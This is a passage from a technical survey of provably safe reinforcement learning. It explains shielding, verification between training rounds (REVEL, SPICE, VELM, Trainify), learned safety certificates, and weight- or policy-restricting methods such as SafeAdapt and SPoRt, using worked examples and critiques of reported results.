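Feng and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the form of the equations and all but a few of the quantities in them. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, assumes less. It replaces the equations with a linear model learned from data, because formal methods often fail to scale to systems with many dimensions. The shield uses this model to check several steps ahead.

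*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* describes a shield that estimates hidden properties, such as a robot's mass or friction, while the robot moves. The shield sets its safety margin by conformal prediction, which uses the errors of past predictions. For example, if the 95th smallest of 99 past errors is 0.2 m, the next error will be at most 0.2 m with at least 95% probability. Basic conformal prediction requires the new error to come from the same distribution as the old ones. That can fail during training, because a changing policy takes the robot into unfamiliar states.

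In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how far an agent can explore without ever breaking a safety constraint. Their agent starts with an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The model is well-calibrated if this set always contains the true next state.

The agent uses this model to compute a feasible zone, which works like the winning region of an absolute shield but consists of state-action pairs. The zone keeps the agent safe as long as the model is well-calibrated.

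A more accurate model rules out more bad outcomes, which makes the zone larger. The agent can then collect data in new places, which makes the model more accurate. The method alternates between updating the zone and the model until neither improves, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium.

An example shows how the zone grows. A robot stands on a smooth floor, 1.25 m from a trench, and pushes itself with strength u. A push of 1.0 is known to move it 1.00 m. The Lipschitz constant is also known to be 1.5, which means that changing the push by 0.1 changes the distance by at most 0.15 m.

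1. A push of 1.2 could move the robot between 0.70 and 1.30 m. It might fall into the trench, so this push is outside the zone.
2. A push of 1.1 moves it at most 1.15 m. The robot tries this and travels 1.08 m.
3. From the new measurement, a push of 1.2 can move it at most 1.23 m, so this push is now inside the zone.

The robot has to return to its starting point before each trial. Yang and colleagues assume that the experimenter can place the agent in any state, but that nobody can stop a run just before an accident.

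Exploration of this kind provably needs some continuity assumption, because otherwise data from inside the zone would give no information about what lies outside it. The choice of Lipschitz constant is therefore critical. If the floor turns to ice and the robot slides further than the constant allows, the model is no longer well-calibrated and the robot may fall. A very high constant avoids this danger but forces the robot to explore in tiny steps.

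Yang and colleagues prove that, with the full method, the model never becomes less certain, the zone never shrinks, and both converge to the equilibrium. Computing the most certain model exactly is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm uses an approximation. On classic control tasks, it expanded the zone without violations and reached the equilibrium within a few rounds. The theory assumes a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

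The equilibrium can also leave out safe actions. Suppose pushes above 2.0 would carry the robot over the trench to solid floor. To learn this from its own trials, the robot would need to measure pushes between 1.3 and 2.0, which would drop it into the trench.

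## Verifying the policy between rounds of training

A training program can also pause at intervals, verify the current policy and use the result in the next round. A single proof about the network itself can take longer than the training between two pauses. To avoid this delay, REVEL verifies a much simpler policy and lets it override the network, while Trainify changes the network's input so that the verifier never has to analyse the weights.

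### REVEL: a simple policy that can override the network

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, build the agent from three components:

- f, a neural network that proposes an action
- g, a symbolic policy, which consists of a few linear rules that each cover one part of the state space
- φ, a set of states in which g is provably safe

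The set φ is an inductive invariant. It contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and whenever g acts in a state in φ, the next state is in φ too. In state s, the agent takes the action

f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

where P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow action a in the worst case. An agent that starts in φ therefore stays there, whatever the network proposes.

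Suppose a robot has to approach a wall without touching it. Its distance from the wall is x metres, and each movement can be off by up to 0.1 m. The symbolic policy moves the robot forward by 0.4·(x − 1), which gradually brings it to about 1 m from the wall. The interval [0.75, 5] is an invariant under this policy. From 0.75 m, the robot backs away by 0.1 m and ends between 0.75 and 0.95 m, and from 5 m it ends between 3.3 and 3.5 m. If the network proposes a 1.5 m move from x = 2, the robot could end between 0.4 and 0.6 m. It would not touch the wall, but it would leave the invariant, so the symbolic policy acts instead and moves the robot 0.4 m.

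REVEL starts with a symbolic policy that an engineer has built by hand, then repeats this cycle:

1. It trains a network to imitate g, and combines the network with g and φ.
2. It improves the network by gradient steps. Because g and φ don't change, the combined policy stays safe however the weights move.
3. It projects the combined policy back onto the symbolic ones, which means that it looks for linear rules that imitate the combined policy as closely as possible.
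4. It verifies the new rules, and the new g and φ replace the old ones.

The program carries out the last two steps together. It splits one part of the state space in two and fits a separate linear rule to each half. Before each fitting step, it proves that every set of coefficients in a box around the current ones is safe. If the step takes the coefficients outside the box, the program moves them back to its edge. Proving a box safe is manageable for a handful of coefficients, but proving a region of network weights safe requires the methods in the next section.

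Suppose the network learns that stopping closer to the wall earns more reward. A new rule that imitates the network might be 0.6·(x − 0.5), for which [0.3, 5] is an invariant. The 1.5 m move from x = 2 now passes the test, whereas a fixed shield would have blocked it throughout training.

### Violations, rewards and computing time

The researchers tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. They compared it with CPO and with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions that here received a penalty for violations. Both had violations on eight of the ten tasks. Results for half of the tasks show how much the numbers varied:

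| Task | Violations per run, DDPG | Violations per run, CPO | REVEL: network training | REVEL: shield updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 1 h 13 min | 4 h 25 min |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 min | 3 h 33 min |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107 | 0 | 16 min | 7 h 5 min |

CPO is designed for safe exploration, but it had more violations than DDPG on five of the ten tasks. The paper gives no violation counts for REVEL, which is proven to have none as long as the simulator stays within the worst-case model.

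REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks. It did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two. The researchers also ran a version that kept the original hand-built shield, to test whether updating the shield helps. REVEL outperformed this version on four tasks, two by a wide margin. In cruise control, the fixed shield made the car slow down early, whereas REVEL's car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

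This flexibility takes a lot of computing time. Shield updates took 87% of that time on average, excluding the cruise control and pendulum tasks, which have simple safety properties. Each run had only five updates, so a single update on the two-dimensional noisy road took about 85 minutes. Verifying the networks directly would still have been slower, since leading tools at the time failed to verify a single network from these tasks within half an hour.

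### What the REVEL proof assumes

The engineer must supply P#, the worst-case model. It has to be conservative, like the model behind an absolute shield. Anderson and colleagues wrote one by hand for each task. To keep verification feasible, they enclosed curved functions between straight lines. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, sin x lies between 0.84x and x. Because the model doesn't change during training, an unnecessarily wide bound restricts the agent throughout.

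The invariant in the definition protects the agent forever, but the experiments used a weaker property that covers a fixed number of steps from any state in φ. This property is certain to protect the agent for a whole episode only if that number is at least the episode's length, which was 100 or 200 steps.

The researchers also prove a bound on the average performance of the symbolic policies. The bound gets worse the more often g overrides the network, because the outcome of g's action contains no information about how to improve f. The proof assumes that expected cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning, so the bound is more useful for explaining the trend than for predicting any particular result.

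### SPICE: learning the model one step at a time

Three of the REVEL researchers later removed the need for a handwritten model. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes their system, SPICE, which uses the agent's own data to learn a model that predicts the next state. Before each action, SPICE approximates this model with a linear one near the current state and works out which actions are safe.

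It does this with weakest preconditions, a technique from program verification. The weakest precondition of a desired result is the least restrictive condition that guarantees it. In the paper's example, a car must keep its speed at or below 1. An acceleration a changes the speed by 0.1a, with an error of up to 0.01. The car is moving at 0.9, and SPICE looks two steps ahead. Working backwards from the speed limit and assuming the worst errors, it gets two conditions on the accelerations a₀ and a₁:

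0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1
0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

If the network proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE replaces it with the nearest value that leaves some safe choice for a₁. The paper gives this value as 0.8, which is correct only if the car cannot brake at the second step. If it can brake, a₀ = 0.9 is also safe, provided that a₁ is −0.1 or lower.

Let δ be the probability that the model's error at a single step is larger than the bound. The theorem guarantees that the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ, for any i up to the number of steps that SPICE looks ahead. The paper's formula for how accurate the model must be is wrong. For 95% safety over five steps, it would allow the model to exceed its error bound 98% of the time, when the correct limit is about 1%.

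SPICE looks only a few steps ahead, which is a more serious weakness, as it was for the Pac-Man shield. It cannot look much further because its linear approximation is accurate only near the current state.

The researchers tested SPICE on the REVEL tasks and report 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than a method that uses a neural network to predict danger. These figures come from geometric means of the ratios on each task, which give great weight to tasks where SPICE had almost no violations. Adding up the violations on all ten tasks gives smaller reductions of 66% and 44%. SPICE still had 1,861 violations on one obstacle task and 1,211 on the pendulum. REVEL's handwritten models would have ruled these out.

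### VELM: verifying a whole run in a learned model

Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, present VELM, which keeps REVEL's combination of a network and a simple policy but learns the model as an explicit formula. Each round has five steps:

1. A symbolic regression program searches for a formula that fits the recorded transitions. It can combine basic arithmetic with sines and cosines.
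2. VELM adds an error band to the formula, as wide as the largest error in the data so far.
3. It trains the network inside this learned model.
4. It fits a linear controller to the network, with different coefficients for each time step, and penalises the controller for any unsafe states that the verifier finds it could reach.
5. It computes all the states that the verified controller can reach over the whole task. In the real environment, the network may act only if the next state is certain to stay inside these sets. Otherwise the linear controller acts.

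VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE across ten tasks, and almost all of its violations came from the first policy. It also interfered less, overriding 12% of the network's actions in CartPole, compared with 81% for SPICE. In most tasks, its rewards were close to those of an algorithm with no safety mechanism.

The probability guarantee has the same form as SPICE's, and Wang and Zhu repeat the faulty accuracy formula. Their error band is also only an estimate. If every error came from one fixed distribution, the next one would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the largest of 10,000 earlier ones, or about 2% over 200 steps. In practice the risk may be higher, because VELM fits its model to the same data it uses to estimate the band, and the changing policy takes the agent into new states. VELM normally refits the model only after an observation falls outside the band, when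 the agent has already acted on a wrong model.

Neither SPICE nor VELM protects the agent in the first round, because there is no model yet to verify against. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious handwritten model and refining it with data, which would require some of the work that SPICE was meant to avoid.

### Trainify: one action for each box of states

*Trainify*, a framework published in 2022 by Jin, Tian and colleagues, makes the network itself easy to verify. It divides the state space into boxes, called abstract states. The network receives the lower and upper bounds of the current box instead of the exact state, so it has twice the usual number of inputs and takes the same action throughout a box.

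The verifier only has to run the network once to find that action. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate an interval for each state variable that covers all its possible next values. Every box that overlaps these intervals is a possible successor. This produces a finite map of boxes and transitions. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, can then test the map against rules in temporal logic. Unlike the logic used for shields, this logic includes "eventually", so the researchers could also prove that a car reaches a hilltop.

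The model checker returns any boxes where a rule fails. Trainify splits those boxes, trains the network on the finer division and checks again. Researchers in program verification call this counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

For example, suppose a robot stands on a table with a wall at x = 0 and an edge at x = 1. At each step it moves 0.3 m forward or back, stopping if it reaches the wall. Box A is the table, [0, 1], and box B is the region beyond the edge, up to x = 2. The robot earns reward for staying near the middle of the table.

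1. In the first round, the network learns to go forward in A. The possible next positions are [0.3, 1.3], which overlap B, so the model checker reports A as a counterexample.
2. Trainify splits A into A₁ = [0, 0.5] and A₂ = [0.5, 1].
3. In the second round, the network learns to go forward in A₁ and back in A₂. The next positions are [0.3, 0.8] from A₁ and [0.2, 0.7] from A₂. Neither range overlaps B, so the policy passes.

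Before the split, the only safe policy was to go back everywhere and end up against the wall. Refinement therefore allows the network to earn more reward and makes the proof more precise.

Some counterexamples are false. Suppose the robot moves 0.6 m per step and starts at exactly 0.3. With the second policy, it alternates between 0.3 and 0.9 and never falls. But A₁ also contains 0.45, from which a step forward would take the robot over the edge, so the check fails. Jin and colleagues split such boxes without testing whether the counterexample is real, because a box doesn't record the exact starting state. This leads to more rounds of training. To limit the number of boxes, they split only along the variables that appear in the property. In a system with six variables, halving along all of them would turn each failed box into 64.

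### Results and a weak point in the proof

Trainify produced policies that passed all 16 checks on six control tasks. For policies from ordinary training, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved only 8 of the 16. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Verisig does not support six of the eight unproved properties, but simulations did find violations of three of the eight. Rewards were about the same with both kinds of training.

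Network size hardly affected Trainify's verification time. On the mountain-car task, going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer raised Trainify's time from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 46 seconds to more than an hour. The number of boxes affects Trainify's time much more, and one check of CartPole took 54 minutes on average.

The soundness of the proof depends on the intervals for the next states. Trainify finds their endpoints with a general-purpose numerical optimiser, which on a curved function can stop at a point that is not the true maximum. The interval would then be too narrow, and the verifier could miss a dangerous transition. Interval arithmetic would avoid this problem. The paper's mountain-car example also has an interval that is too narrow, though probably because of an arithmetic slip. The paper gives the highest next speed as 0.0165, but the printed formula reaches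 0.0189. Trainify also requires the equations of motion to be known and free of randomness.

### Safe while learning, or safe when finished

REVEL's guarantee covers every action the agent takes in training, because a verified policy can take over from the first step, whereas Trainify's covers only the policy that eventually passes verification. In the table example, Trainify would not prevent the robot from driving over the edge hundreds of times before the first check.

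After training, however, the policy from Trainify can run alone because it has its own proof. REVEL's network has none, so it stays safe only while the worst-case test and the symbolic policy remain in place.

### Counterexamples as lessons

A failed check can also show what further training should improve. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) introduces Reintrainer, which measures how far the current network is from satisfying each property. Suppose the output should be above 0 whenever the input is positive. Reintrainer keeps changing the threshold and calling the verifier until it finds the strictest version that holds. If this is "above −5" in one round and "above −2" in the next, the network is getting closer to satisfying the property.

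Reintrainer then adjusts the reward, with larger penalties for larger violations, taking into account how strongly each input affects the output. The network keeps its normal structure, so this works with standard training software. Yang and colleagues report better rewards and better compliance with the properties than Trainify on six public benchmarks. The measurement takes a lot of computation because each threshold needs another run of the verifier. For one property with one adjustable number, narrowing a range of 8 to within 0.1 takes seven runs after the two that test its ends.

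*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples to choose where training episodes begin. The policies are decision trees, which apply a series of tests such as "is the pole's angle below 0.05?" and end in a fixed action. The tests cut a box of states along straight lines, so the verifier can follow all reachable states step by step. When some of these states become unsafe, the verifier traces them back to an earlier point where the policy could still have acted differently, and half of the next training episodes start there.

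This resembles ε-retrain, but the starting areas come from the verifier instead of from crashes, so they can include failures that the agent has never experienced. To isolate the effect, König and colleagues ran the same loop with ordinary starting states:

| Result | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: steps proved safe, on average | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
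| Mountain car: runs that ended with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The counterexamples helped, although much of the improvement came from training further and keeping a new policy only if it did at least as well in the check. The verifier did not prove any CartPole policy safe for all 200 steps. It ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples. The average return in CartPole also fell from 496 to 423, perhaps because the extra training covered only 200 steps while the return is measured over 500.

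The CartPole results also show that a high return does not establish that a policy is safe. The verifier could not prove any of six policies with nearly perfect returns safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one of them safe for only 27. For another, the researchers sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to a real failure. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding one.

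### Training a certificate

The methods so far prove safety by following sets of states through time. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the numbers meet certain conditions at each step, the policy is safe for the whole run, so there is no need to follow sets of states.

For the robot on the table, let V(x) = x − 0.85 and call a state certified if V(x) ≤ 0. Two conditions make this a valid certificate:

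- Every certified state is safe. This holds because 0.85 m is short of the edge.
- The policy takes every certified state to another certified state. This holds because the robot never ends a step beyond 0.8 m.

A neural network can learn such a function by trial and error. Suppose its first attempt is V(x) = x − 0.75. A verifier finds that the robot moves from x = 0.48, which is certified, to x = 0.78, which is not. This counterexample goes into the training data, and retraining moves the boundary outwards. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more counterexamples. If a counterexample reveals a mistake in the policy, the program can retrain the policy and the certificate together.

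Žikelić and colleagues developed a well-known version of this loop for environments with randomness. Their certificates are supermartingales, which are functions whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose such a function V is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state, and is at least 20 in every unsafe state. The agent then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with 1 coin, never borrows and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. If V also falls by at least a fixed amount on average at each step until the agent reaches its target, the certificate proves that the agent gets there unless it enters the unsafe region first.

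### Better counterexamples for Hamilton-Jacobi certificates

Finding counterexamples quickly is the main practical difficulty. Exact verification is slow, so programs usually search for violations with faster methods and call the exact verifier only when the search finds nothing. A search that often misses violations leads to many unnecessary calls.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) improves the search for counterexamples. Its certificate is a neural approximation of the Hamilton-Jacobi value described earlier, with the sign reversed so that zero or less means safe. Earlier work looked for violations one at a time by following the gradient from a starting point, which can miss violations elsewhere. The new method trains a set of random decision trees to recognise violating states. The trees divide the state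 space into boxes, and the program draws candidate counterexamples from boxes where the trees agree in predicting a violation. It checks each candidate before using it, so an inaccurate box wastes time but doesn't corrupt the training data. The exact verifier still makes the final check on the certificate.

On a robot arm with six state variables, the certified region grew from 49% to 70% of the truly safe states, and the average time fell from 133 to 29 minutes. Drawing counterexamples at random failed to produce a verified certificate for the arm within 5,000 rounds. On CartPole, the new method was about four times as fast but certified a slightly smaller region, because boxes fit the curved boundaries badly.

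This loop trains the certificate for a fixed backup controller, not the policy, which can be any controller that the certificate then shields. Clement and colleagues used such a certificate on a model racing car. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car crashed every time without the shield and never with it. But the backup controller alone crashed in four of the five, even though the certificate covers it. The proof assumes that the width of the free corridor stays constant and that the learned model of the backup's motion is exact, and at least the first assumption did not hold in the simulation. The shielded car also had a planner to steer it around obstacles and emergency braking for states outside the certified region, so the certificate alone does not explain why it avoided crashing.

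### Proofs for learned models

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCORS, a method for training a policy when the equations of motion are unknown. ReCORS learns a model of the environment, uses conformal prediction to put error margins around the model's forecasts, and calculates whether every state within those margins is safe up to a chosen horizon. It does not use a certificate function. A second network approximates the margins during training so that gradient steps can improve reward and safety together.

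The margins have to hold for a whole run. If each step were treated separately, 95% confidence over 50 steps would require 99.9% at each step, and conformal prediction needs at least 999 recorded runs to give a finite margin at that level. ReCORS instead scores each run by its largest weighted error at any step. A finite margin at 95% then requires only 19 runs, although more data make the margin more reliable.

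Ma and colleagues report that their method achieved high rewards and the strongest provable guarantees among the methods they compared, in seven settings that included drone control and lane following. The guarantee is probabilistic and holds up to the chosen horizon. It covers only the policy that the verifier examines, so it does not make data collection safe.

### Why the loop may never finish

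None of these loops is certain to end with a proof, most simply because a safe policy may not exist. If the table robot could start at x = 0.95 already rolling too fast to stop, every policy would fail and Trainify would keep splitting boxes forever. A user cannot tell from a failed check whether no safe policy exists or the agent needs more training.

A proof can also fail at the boundary. Suppose the robot moves 0.5 m per step and the network outputs "forward" for the box [0, 0.5]. The next positions are [0.5, 1], which touches the edge at 1. However often Trainify halves the box, the piece that ends at 0.5 still leads to the edge. The proof can succeed only if the network learns a different action for that piece.

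Correcting one counterexample may create another in a region that had already passed verification, so researchers limit the number of rounds or the running time. VESPA stops after 5 or 11 rounds, depending on the task, and Clement and colleagues stopped each run after 150 minutes. The older gradient search reached that time limit on the racing car without producing a certificate.

Each round of verification takes less computation if it reuses work from earlier rounds. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu et al. (2024) reuse information from the previous verification, which is still useful because a gradient step changes the network only slightly. They also train several controllers for different starting states, because a single controller that is safe from all of them can be very hard to find. On five control problems, they verified safety over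 horizons up to ten times as long as earlier methods could.

The systems are still small. VESPA's two tasks have two and four state variables, Clement and colleagues' have between two and six, and VELM's largest has seven. The simulated robot in the CROP experiments has 23 inputs. If Trainify divided the range of each input in half once, it would have more than eight million boxes to check, and each would be far too large to determine whether the robot is about to hit something.

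## Restricting weight updates to a region proved safe

Most of the methods in the previous section need a new proof whenever training changes the policy. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead starts with a policy that is already safe, verifies once that every weight setting in a box around it is safe, and then lets training move the weights anywhere inside the box.

SafeAdapt is a method for an agent that has learned one task and now has to learn another. Both tasks use the same weights, so learning the second can erase what the agent learned about danger in the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

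### From a list of unsafe actions to a box of weights

SafeAdapt has three phases:

1. It lists every state of the original task that has at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions there. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. For a grid of ice with holes, a short rule generates the list: next to a hole, do not move towards it.
2. It gives each weight θᵢ an interval from θᵢ − αᵢ to θᵢ + αᵢ. It makes the resulting box as large as it can while still proving that the highest-scoring action is safe in every listed state.
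3. It trains the agent on the new task with PPO. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

The proof uses interval propagation, but here the state is fixed and the weights vary. From the second layer on, the program has to multiply intervals by intervals, because both the weights and the values they act on are uncertain.

Enlarging the box by gradient steps requires a smooth measure of safety, but whether the policy's most probable action is safe is a yes-or-no property. The program therefore uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability is above k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. With three safe actions, the total has to exceed 75%.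 A policy can fail this test and still be safe. For example, if the only safe action has a probability of 25% and four unsafe ones have 18.75% each, the safe action is still the most probable.

### How far a weight can move

Suppose a robot has an obstacle ahead, so turning left is safe and driving forward is not. Its network has a single hidden neuron, which receives an input of 1 in this state and multiplies it by a weight w = 2. A second weight, v = 1, turns the result into the score for left:

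score for left = v · ReLU(w · 1) = 2

The score for forward is always 1, so left wins as long as v·w is above 1. If only w changes, it can fall almost to 1. If only v changes, it can fall almost to 0.5. But if both fall that far together, the score for left is about 0.5 and the robot drives into the obstacle. The box has to be safe for the worst combination. The largest one around the current weights lets w move by about 0.58 and v by about 0.29:

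(2 − 0.58) · (1 − 0.29) = 1.42 · 0.71 ≈ 1.01

If PPO then proposes w = 1.3 and v = 1.2, the score for left would be 1.56, which is safe. The program still moves w back to 1.42, because the box does not contain 1.3.

### What the guarantee covers

Anisimov and colleagues prove that, for every weight setting in the box, the highest-scoring action is safe in every listed state. The list contains every state in the original task where the agent could make an unsafe choice. Therefore, an agent that starts this task in a safe state and always takes the highest-scoring action never reaches an unsafe state.

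The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, at least one safe action in every listed state, and a starting policy that already passes the probability test. SafeAdapt does not protect the agent while it learns that starting policy. In the experiments, the researchers trained the starting policy with ordinary PPO, then corrected it on the listed states until it chose a safe action in each one.

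The list does not include the new task's hazards, so if the new task has a hole where the original had solid ice, the agent can fall in while it learns. The proof does not cover random exploratory actions either. At the corner of the box in the example, the scores are 1.01 and 1, so a robot that chooses actions at random, weighted by their scores, would drive forward almost half the time.

The labels also reflect an action's safety only one step ahead. A car going too fast to stop has no safe action left, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The labels would have to rule out the earlier choices that led there, as a shield's winning region does. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving labels from a shield as future work.

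With a finite list, the trainer can get the same guarantee more simply by running the network on every listed state after each update and undoing the update if any choice is unsafe. On a 4-by-4 grid, this takes at most 16 runs of a small network per update, and it allows safe weights outside the box, such as 1.3 and 1.2 above. The box is more useful if somebody else will update the network without access to the list, or if the states are continuous and each check is slow. SafeAdapt does not yet handle continuous states.

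### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode. In Poisoned Apple, it earns 1 point for each safe apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one. In each environment, the second task has the holes or apples in different positions.

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC penalises changes to the weights, with larger penalties for those that mattered most in the first task. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, whereas no reward can move a weight out of the box. The table gives averages over ten runs:

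| Task | Method | Safe choices in listed states | Safe runs, original task | Reward, original task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
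| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, unrestricted PPO made the wrong choice in only about one in eight of the listed states, yet the agent fell into a hole in nine runs out of ten. A single wrong choice on the agent's path is enough to cause a fall. On Poisoned Apple, no method led the agent to a poisoned apple in the original task, so SafeAdapt's advantage was limited to states the agent did not visit. Although SafeAdapt preserved safety, its reward on the original Poisoned Apple task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted PPO.

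The comparison's setup favours SafeAdapt, which had a complete list of unsafe actions that EWC did not use. The researchers also report only one penalty strength for EWC. EWC's lower average reward of 0.86 on the new apple task could come from a single bad run, since nine runs at 0.96 and one at −0.04 would average exactly 0.86.

Frozen Lake is also an easy case because the network receives a label for the current task. If this label is 0 in the original task and 1 in the new one, the weights attached to it are multiplied by 0 in every listed state, so they can take any value without affecting the proof. The network can use them to learn a new route. Poisoned Apple has no such label, although the network receives the apples' positions.

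On larger lakes, the other methods forgot more. On an 8-by-8 grid, unrestricted PPO chose safely in 49% of the listed states and EWC in 79%, compared with 100% for SafeAdapt. But SafeAdapt learned the new task in only 88% of runs, while both competitors always learned it. (Anisimov and colleagues state that they used ten runs, but 88% fits seven successes out of eight.)

### Deeper networks and smaller boxes

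In the one-neuron example, each weight could move by 29% of its value. If the score for left were the product of ten weights instead of two, each could move by only 6.7% before the worst combination of changes gave forward the higher score. With 50 weights, the limit would be 1.4%.

Interval propagation reduces the box further because it overestimates the range of the scores. Suppose the hidden neuron's output is w = 2, the score for left is 2w and the score for forward is w. Left wins for any positive w. But the method bounds the two scores separately, so the lowest score for left has to exceed the highest score for forward. If w can move by r, this means

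2(2 − r) > 2 + r

so r has to stay below 0.67, although w could safely fall almost to zero.

The procedure for finding the box comes from *Provably Safe Model Updates* by Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), who developed it for image and text classifiers. They use a fast formula for multiplying intervals that adds some overestimation of its own, which would cut the permitted change in the two-weight example from 29% to 22%. They warn that the bounds loosen as networks become deeper and wider, and that the early layers may be effectively frozen. For a large image network and for language models, they certified only the last part of the network and kept the rest fixed.

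The largest box is not necessarily the best one for learning, because the program can increase the volume by widening the intervals of weights that barely matter while the weights needed for the next task stay almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the most useful boxes appeared early in the search, so they save several and choose among them later. Knowing the next task also helps. In a digit-recognition test, they used sample data from the second task to decide which weights needed to be able to change, and froze the other 82.5%. Accuracy on that task rose from 20% to 73%.

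Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues had already used weight intervals to limit forgetting in image classifiers in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022). A stricter guarantee made the intervals shrink faster, and the network learned later tasks less well. The guarantee was also very pessimistic, since accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% even when only 5% of the correct answers were protected. They caution that a very deep network or a long series of tasks could shrink the box formed by the intervals to zero volume. Learning would then stop, because the weights for each new task have to stay inside the boxes of all earlier ones.

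Anisimov and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons. They left studying how network design affects the box to future work.

### Limiting how much the policy changes

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, restrict the policy's action probabilities instead of its weights. They first run a base policy for many episodes. If no episode violates the safety property, they can use the same calculation as ε-ProVe to find, at a chosen confidence level, an upper bound ε_base on the probability of a violation. A similar formula applies if a few episodes violate the property.

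The new policy may then make any action at most α times as probable as the base policy does:

π_task(a | s) / π_base(a | s) ≤ α for every state s and action a

If an episode has at most T steps, the new policy's violation probability is at most

ε_task = ε_base · αᵀ

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and the environment's responses. Only the action probabilities have changed, each by a factor of at most α, so no unsafe run can be more than αᵀ times as likely as before.

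The bound weakens quickly as episodes get longer. With ε_base = 0.9%:

| Steps per episode | Bound with α = 1.12 | Largest α that keeps the bound at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 1.27 |
| 21 | 9.7% | 1.12 |
| 50 | Above 100% | 1.05 |
| 100 | Above 100% | 1.02 |

With α = 1.02, an action that the base policy takes 20% of the time can rise to only 20.4%.

Unlike SafeAdapt, SPoRt covers random exploratory actions. Before each action, it finds the permitted distribution closest to the network's output, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. The method needs no model or list of unsafe actions, but the environment and starting states must stay the same. As with the risk-budget shield, the limit applies to each episode, so violations can still add up over long training runs.

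Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 episodes with the base policy gave ε_base = 0.9%. To keep T small, they made each action last up to ten times longer than usual and capped episodes at 21 steps. With α = 1.12, the robot reached the goal 2.1% faster, and the bound on violations rose to 10%. With α at about 1.25, the bound reached 100% and was no longer useful.

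The policies were much safer than the formula suggests. From 1,000 test episodes at each setting, the researchers calculated an upper limit of about 2.5% throughout this range. The limit was still 2.5% for a policy trained under the restriction with α = 100, which was 14.3% faster than the base policy. This larger gain had good test results but no useful guarantee in advance.

### Taking steps that preserve a safety margin

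*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of each update according to the policy's margin, which is how far its expected harmlessness score is above a required threshold. People judge the agent's outputs, and the agent has to be as helpful as possible while keeping its score above that threshold.

A zeroth-order method estimates how to improve the policy without calculating derivatives. It changes the weights slightly in random directions and asks people to compare the results. These trial policies could be harmful too, so the guarantee has to include them. The algorithm maximises

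expected helpfulness + η · Σ log(marginᵢ)

where η is a small positive constant. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which pushes the policy away from the limit. The program uses a cautious estimate of each margin and chooses a step small enough that no update uses up more than half of it.

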